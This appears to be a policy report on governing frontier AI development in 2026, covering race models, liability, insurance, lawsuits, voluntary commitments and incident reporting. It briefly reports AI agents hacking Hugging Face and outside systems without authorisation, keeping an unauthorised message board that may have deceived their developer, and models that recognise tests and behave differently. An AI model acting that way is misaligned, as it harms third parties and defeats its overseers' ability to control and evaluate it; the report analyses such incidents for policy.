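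A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has now added x to the risk of disaster. Further cuts stop paying when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

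s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both lower safety. A higher μ raises it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

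| Teams | Enmity | No team's skill is known | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak has good reason to take more risk. If everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety until catching up is no longer worthwhile for the rival. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

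Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. When each team knows only its own skill, with μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

The result about knowledge gives little reason to oppose transparency laws. These laws mainly make companies publish their safety practices, while the dangerous knowledge in the model is about skill. A public report on a new AI system will also reveal something about its abilities, but companies already advertise those.

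The model is more useful for comparing one team's caution with a rule that binds both. If two teams are at full enmity and know neither their own skill nor their rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If only one team moves to complete safety, its chance of winning drops from 50 to 12.5 percent and its payoff halves. The risk of disaster falls only to about 44 percent, because the less cautious rival now wins most of the time. If a rule forces both teams to be completely safe, each still wins half the time, both payoffs double and the risk disappears. Both teams would therefore support the rule, even though either would lose by adopting complete safety alone.

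Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas several companies sell AI models of similar strength and replace them every few months. It leaves out customers and courts, and it assumes that safety work always slows a company down, although some of it also improves the product. A real rule would also bind only companies within its jurisdiction. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

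### Whether safety attracts staff and customers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a company leading by example speeds up the whole field.

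This is one chief executive's account of his own company's strategy, which makes it a weak basis for policy. Some indirect support comes from a petition that AI company staff signed in July 2026, which asked for help in preparing to slow AI development. An estimated 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI lab DeepMind, according to figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, and the petition may have spread faster among friends at Anthropic. Still, we would expect this pattern if people worried about AI prefer to work there.

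But this supports only the first half of Amodei's claim. It doesn't show the second half, that rivals change their behaviour. A company that attracts the most cautious researchers could instead leave its rivals with fewer of them.

Much of the evidence for a race to the bottom also comes from the companies. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This admission deserves more weight than Amodei's stories about recruits, even though a company that abandons a promise has an obvious motive to blame its rivals. It damages the reputation that a race to the top relies on, and it comes from the company with the best claim to be leading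 one.

Competition probably makes AI products more reliable while doing little about catastrophic risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that market forces do much more to prevent small accidents, and accidents that hurt a product's own users, than to prevent catastrophes that hit outsiders. An office whose AI agent deletes its files will switch suppliers, but the victims of an engineered virus may never have been customers of the company whose model helped design it.

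### What the companies' own staff asked for

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" is the clearest evidence that people inside the companies feel unable to slow down alone. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and the total soon passed 1,200. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

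The letter describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work.

The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". They want the option of one, with an outside body to check that every company complies. The letter also doesn't mention licences, penalties or any other binding duty, so it is a mistake to count all the signatories as supporters of mandatory regulation.

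There are reasons to discount the letter. The signatories were only about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though they included many senior people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the letter wasn't purely a staff protest. It is also convenient for people in a dangerous business to believe that their rivals force them to act as they do.

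If self-interest explains the signatories' support for a slowdown, the more plausible motive is that it would help established companies as a group at the expense of newcomers. A slowdown could also preserve the leading company's advantage, but that would explain only that company's support, and the signatories work for fierce competitors.

Even if the signatories exaggerate the pressure, their belief in it matters, because each company in a race acts on what it expects the others to do. A company that thinks its rivals will never slow down behaves the same way whether or not it is right.

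### Why the companies cannot simply agree

If all the companies would prefer a slower race, they could agree on one among themselves. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to coordinate their pace, which the lawmakers described as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

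Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to compete less, is an obstacle to AI companies slowing down together. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to do so, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division publicly agreed with him the same day. Within a week, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to slow progress would give subscribers less for their money, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

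The suit may fail, because publicly agreeing with an essay falls short of making a deal. But the risk of such suits is enough to make company lawyers nervous about safety talks between rivals. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some of these talks. Altman replied that the companies could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

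A statute avoids most of this problem, because companies that obey the same legal duty are not conspiring. Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, points to FINRA, an industry-run body that, under government supervision, writes binding rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Congress wrote this arrangement into law, so the firms can follow common standards without breaking antitrust law. Hawley's worry still applies to any body the companies run themselves, since they could use safety rules to keep out competitors.

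### When courts do better than regulators

If liability law always made companies pay in full for the harm they cause, a developer would adopt every worthwhile safeguard without being required to. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell examined when liability falls short of this by comparing it with regulation on four points: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the company that causes harm can pay for it, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

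The best argument for relying on liability law for AI is that companies may know more than regulators. If a company understands the danger better than officials do, it makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and pay damages for its mistakes. Thomas notes that much of what matters about training and testing is secret or exists only in insiders' heads. Government pay and hiring rules also make it hard to employ people who could interpret this information.

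Companies don't know more than regulators about every risk, though. Intelligence agencies know more than companies do about weapons programmes and hostile states. OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. A regulator can also order a test whose result neither it nor the company yet knows.

Developers' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause is an argument for regulation, but only for the largest harms. An attack on the scale of NotPetya would cost about $10 billion, and a developer worth $1 trillion could pay for a hundred of those, so liability gives it a good reason to prevent them. Liability doesn't give it enough reason to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe, because it would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damages. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Much smaller damages would bankrupt a small developer, which can still release an open-weight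 model that does enormous harm.

The third point, whether victims will sue, also favours regulation. If only one harm in five leads to a successful claim, even a very rich developer pays for only a fifth of the damage, and after human extinction nobody could sue at all. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI told it. A less forthcoming developer might never have faced a claim, which is a reason for regulators to require incident reports even if they leave everything else to the courts.

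Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong, while regulators inspect careful and careless companies alike. This is a strong argument against inspecting every business that uses AI, but it applies only weakly to supervising frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Thomas expects that a body like FINRA for AI would have perhaps a dozen members.

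Shavell concluded that it often makes sense to use liability and regulation together. A natural division for AI would leave most everyday and medium-sized harms to the courts and use regulation for harms that no company could pay for. But a company may escape liability even for harms it could pay for if victims cannot prove who caused them.

### Proving that a model caused the harm

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's fault. This is hard to show when a model has helped a criminal. Suppose AI makes attackers 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the central estimate for a typical task in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Then 10 out of every 14 successful attacks would have succeeded without AI.

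The chance that AI made the difference in any one case is therefore only 29 percent. If the victims had only these statistics as evidence, all 14 would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the four attacks that AI made possible. If AI instead made success 2.1 times as likely, every victim could win, and the developer would pay even for the attacks that would have succeeded without AI. The developer's incentive to take precautions jumps from much too weak to too strong once AI more than doubles the chance of success.

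Chat records might help prove that a model contributed to a particular crime, for example by showing that the attacker was stuck until the model explained a crucial step. The developer holds those records if it runs the model on its own servers, but usually nobody does if the attacker downloaded an open-weight model. The developer can also argue that the crime, not the model, was the legal cause of the harm. That argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and a safety framework that lists the danger makes it look foreseeable. Liability could therefore encourage companies to write less in their frameworks.

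Causation is simpler when AI agents do damage that nobody asked for, because there is no criminal to blame. The Hugging Face attack would probably have given a plaintiff a fairly good case, though the known damage was small.

### Damages for near misses

Courts could use small cases to punish companies for the larger risks they took, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company that caused a modest accident would pay for that accident, plus punitive damages set to reflect the uninsurable catastrophe it had risked. It would pay these damages while it still had money.

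Suppose that in the earlier example, leaving out the $5 billion safeguard also raises the chance of a smaller accident of the same kind by 10 percentage points. If a court would award $100 billion after such an accident, leaving out the safeguard costs the developer $10 billion on average. That equals the harm to society and is more than the price of the safeguard, so the developer now buys it.

Near-miss damages depend on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. If the smaller accident became only 1 percentage point more likely, the award would have to be $1 trillion, the whole value of the company. If the increase were any smaller, even bankrupting the developer wouldn't make it bear the full risk. Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller accident first, and near-miss damages would do nothing about those.

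American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If an accident did $10 million of damage, that would normally limit the punitive award to about $90 million, roughly a thousandth of the amount required in the example. Courts also usually reserve these awards for malicious or reckless conduct, but a company can create a large risk through a mistake that looks reasonable.

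Under Weil's proposal, a jury would have to decide how likely the catastrophe was, and tens of billions of dollars would depend on its answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such estimates also applies in court. Thomas objects that a law would also need to define a "near miss", and that the definition would quickly become outdated as the technology changed. Weil's idea is still the most promising way to make liability cover catastrophic risk, but it would probably need new legislation.

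### Compulsory insurance

A law could also require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause, as many countries require of drivers. Because the insurer would pay for that harm, it would have reason to charge a reckless developer more, inspect its work, or refuse to cover it. This could offset moral hazard, the tendency of insured people and companies to take less care because somebody else pays.

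Trout asks when the second effect is larger than the first, and finds examples on both sides. Insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. They have also undercharged to win customers, and encouraged box-ticking. To get the good effects for frontier AI, he suggests a law that requires cover for catastrophes, not routine accidents, and encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. Without competitors, that insurer would have no reason to undercharge. The law would also forbid a developer to insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but would presumably benefit from a bigger market.

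The main difficulty is that losses could far exceed what insurers would cover. Thomas reports that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that the government provides a further layer above it. Such a policy would pay one twenty-thousandth of a $10 trillion loss. Because the insurer pays nothing above the policy limit, it has no more reason than the developer to care how far a catastrophe exceeds that limit.

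Insurers would therefore be more useful as inspectors than as a source of compensation, but it isn't clear how well they would inspect. Thomas argues that insurers that cover hacking failed for decades to make their customers safer. They have recently done better, mostly by insisting on basics such as prompt software updates. Such requirements would help with a careless developer, but nobody yet has an equivalent list for keeping a highly capable model under control. Nuclear power is a warning for both sides of the debate, since neither insurance nor direct regulation prevented the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

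Compulsory insurance is in any case a form of mandatory regulation, one that hands much of the regulator's work to a private company.

### Tests of existing law

People who think existing law is enough can point to several official investigations and lawsuits that began in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation of AI companies that summer. An FTC spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the demands are more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make top executives testify.

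The investigation relies on the FTC's power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The ban on deception is easier to apply than the ban on unfairness. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked and its own documents show otherwise, the FTC has a straightforward case. But the deception ban is hard to use against a company that promised little or nothing about safety.

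The FTC's ban on unfair practices goes further, since it can cover conduct that is merely likely to injure consumers. The injury must be substantial, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid it, and the benefits must not outweigh it. A developer could answer that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is not "likely", and that its models bring large benefits. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of this general ban. It must first obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company disobeys it. The investigation may well reveal facts that the public would otherwise never learn, and it could stop misleading claims, but it does not give the FTC power to approve models before release.

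On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

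The suit relies on California's ban on unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI at least as capable as people, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that damages public health or interferes with the public's use of property. Courts have applied this old idea to things like polluted rivers.

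The suit avoids the worst weakness of liability because the plaintiffs want a court order rather than damages. They don't have to wait for a catastrophe, and it doesn't matter whether the companies could pay for one. They must still show that they suffered some loss themselves, and they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives this part of the case some support.

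The rest is unlikely to succeed. A judge would have to find a whole industry's central activity unlawful, even though California's legislature, in SB 53, required frontier developers to publish safety plans and did not forbid their work. If the plaintiffs won, the judge would also have to decide, without a technical staff, which models count as too advanced and what evidence of safety would lift the ban. Developers outside the case could continue their work. A court could more easily justify and supervise a narrower order, such as one requiring better containment of agents during hacking tests.

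State governments have asked courts for less. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October, seeking financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported in November that Florida's request was still pending.

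After Florida made its request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI might have paused without the lawsuit, because Altman had already said in July that the Hugging Face attack forced a pause in training. Its spokesperson added that the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". Any defendant would prefer that, but the race model also supports industry-wide rules, because an order that slows only OpenAI makes it more likely that a rival wins, and the rival may be less careful.

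## What voluntary commitments have and have not achieved

Leading AI companies have made joint safety promises since 2023, so there are now more than three years of evidence about what these promises do. Companies have done useful work that no law required, but several have withdrawn their most demanding promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

### The 2023 White House commitments

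In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons, share information about risks, and guard their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and audio, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

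Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies, using only what the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

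The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average was about 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. The companies had mostly not promised to publish proof, and a detailed description of security measures could help a thief. Weights are also among a developer's most valuable assets, so the low scores probably reflect secrecy more than neglect. But at least one company met each indicator on weight security, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

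Some of the high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no image or sound models got full marks. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

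The study measures what companies did but doesn't establish whether the commitments caused it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. But the members include the largest developers, which have more safety staff and more to publish, so they might have scored just as high without signing any commitments.

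### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which risks become intolerable, but each company chose its own. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

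The deadline had some effect. Before Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit, lists new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Others missed the deadline by a long way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly grades AI companies, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that the Chinese developer Z.ai still had no published framework in mid-2026, and urged the French developer Mistral to publish a full one. Both had signed in Seoul, and neither faced a penalty.

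In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made a similar domestic pledge to assess the safety of their models before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a normal stage on the way to law. Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments let companies find out which practices work before a legislature makes them compulsory, and that this lowers the risk of a badly designed rule. Frontier AI has partly followed this path. Sixteen months after the Seoul summit, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

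Wildeford's main precedent is aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later became the basis of federal rules. But the US government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, when commercial flying was still a small industry. The industry had lobbied for that law. The example is therefore a better argument for learning from industry practice than for delaying regulation. Wildeford doubts that AI allows the decades that aviation had, and expects that voluntary commitments will need the backing of binding rules.

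### Promises to stop

The promise that matters most for catastrophic risk is to stop when a model is too dangerous, and companies have weakened it more than any other. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It removed that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the new version commits the company to delay development only if it believes that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

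Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its pledge to stop, that its rivals were not going to stop, has some merit, and announcing the change was more honest than quietly ignoring the pledge. But such a pledge matters only when stopping requires a large sacrifice, which happens when rivals keep going. Anthropic kept its pledge only until doing so required more than a small sacrifice.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company can defend such a condition, but when several adopt one, a single reckless developer can release all the others from their promises.

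Companies could instead promise to stop if their rivals stop too. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a slowdown on those terms, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these offers depend on developers in several countries, including China, stopping together under terms that everyone can verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it could end.

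### The latest grades

The institute published its newest grades in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, reporting and a survey that five of the companies answered. They considered evidence up to 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
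|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. Four of the eight companies that had been graded before did worse this time, and only Meta did better.

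The grades reflect the standards of the people who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objects that the method penalises open-weight developers, because their customers build in the safety controls. A less worried panel would probably give higher grades. The panel's level of worry matters less for the ranking, or for facts anyone can check, such as whether a company has published a framework.

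OpenAI's score of 83 percent from Wang and colleagues is compatible with its C from the institute. Wang and colleagues credited any adequate public step towards a vaguely worded promise, while the institute's panel judged whether the company's precautions were good enough. A company that promised too little can keep most of its promises and still be unsafe.

The index also identifies weak points in the frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether any internal body can halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking dangerous test results to its decisions about releasing models. In each case, the people who would lose most from a delay can decide whether the framework applies.

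### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the newest joint promise. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is simply the president's preferred name for AI.

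Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
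2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Some commentators discuss a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is almost certainly the same document under another name. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses that name for a four-point plan that the same six companies signed after the same meeting. Londono (2026) also uses it in a Cato Institute commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Londono calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

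A company that breaks the White House's accord with the AI industry faces no set penalty. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

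The signatories disagree with the administration about how much the accord has settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also described it as a start, while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The accord's outside audit goes further on paper than the one in Illinois's law, because its auditors are supposed to judge whether the controls work. But they report to the company's board, and nobody can punish a company that skips the audit. None of the accord's four layers specifies a level of danger at which a company must stop.

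The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company falsely tells customers that it follows the accord, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. Wildeford notes that in negligence cases, courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do. If the four layers became normal practice, a victim could argue that a developer without them had been careless, even if that developer had never signed the accord.

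An earlier agreement is harder to assess. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that a White House meeting with leading AI companies in August 2026 produced another voluntary framework, which the government kept private. The public can shame a company for breaking a promise only if it knows what the company promised.

### What companies have done without a legal duty

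Much of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from voluntary cooperation, and this is the best argument for it. Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. It could test the two Astra models with their safeguards off only because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI also chose to publish its "Critical" rating of them. Companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has disclosed a similar testing incident.

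Companies deserve credit for such disclosures because the disclosures can hurt them, but they continue only as long as the company is willing to make them. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and calls voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design. He includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

Anthropic has gone furthest with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed them for the whole industry in September 2026 and reports that Anthropic has since begun working with some. An ordinary outside evaluator usually sees a nearly finished model for a short time, while an embedded one could follow a model through training, notice when staff are worried, and learn about models the company uses only internally.

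Embedded evaluators have limits. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, because no law requires it. Amodei writes that the White House accord advocated similar steps, but an auditor who checks a company's controls may see far less than someone with an employee's access.

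The most expensive voluntary step so far may be Anthropic's delay of its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the model's main training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, though its smaller-scale research continues.

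Anthropic's six-week delay will probably make little difference to the industry as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is plausible because Anthropic's rivals can keep training and its own researchers can keep experimenting. However, the estimate comes from a model of AI progress and nobody can check it directly. It also leaves out what Anthropic may gain from using the time to make its own model safer.

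In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and in November it postponed a training run though it had no obligation to. A company can behave well without a binding promise, but outsiders could not have predicted this delay from Anthropic's policy, and they cannot rely on another one. In the same essay, Amodei proposes legislation for all frontier developers rather than asking outsiders to rely on voluntary delays, and he presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards that legislation.

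### The dismissals at OpenAI

Voluntary oversight works only if employees can tell evaluators what they know. On 9 October 2026, ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

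OpenAI says its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute the company's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak, one of the three, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that reviewed the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

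Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has good reasons to have rules on sensitive information, since a careless message could expose security flaws or trade secrets, but it could also use those rules to silence critics. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for raising safety concerns. Either way, they show a problem with voluntary evaluation, because OpenAI decides what its staff may tell an evaluator, investigates suspected breaches and chooses the punishment.

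California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. METR, an outside evaluator, is none of these, so a researcher who spoke to it could have trouble claiming that protection. A law could name approved evaluators and specify what staff may tell them.

Staff warnings also achieve little if executives can ignore them. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could ignore the accord's internal checking team in the same way. The accord's board committee might help, if the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

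### Who had to be told about the July attack

In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI voluntarily told Hugging Face within a day of detecting suspicious activity on 19 July, and told the public within two days. For comparison, the table shows what the law would have required if the attack counted as a reportable incident and the deadlines ran from that date.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Who must be told | Deadline |
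|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Yes, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it | EU AI Office | 24 July |
| California SB 53 | Yes | California's Office of Emergency Services | 3 August |
| New York RAISE Act | No | State authority | 22 July |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | State authority | 22 July |

The EU rules fit the case best. Zhang and colleagues note that the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. There is still some doubt about whether the rules apply, because the AI Act's duties cover models on the European market, and one of the models involved was an internal prototype.

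California's law may not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents' unauthorised message board might count as deceiving their developer, but lawyers could argue about whether it showed the materially greater catastrophic risk that the law requires. New York and Illinois use similar definitions, so their shorter deadlines might not have applied either.

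None of these four laws would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or the public. California's incident reports are also exempt from its public records law. In this case, voluntary disclosure informed more people than the law would have, and sooner.

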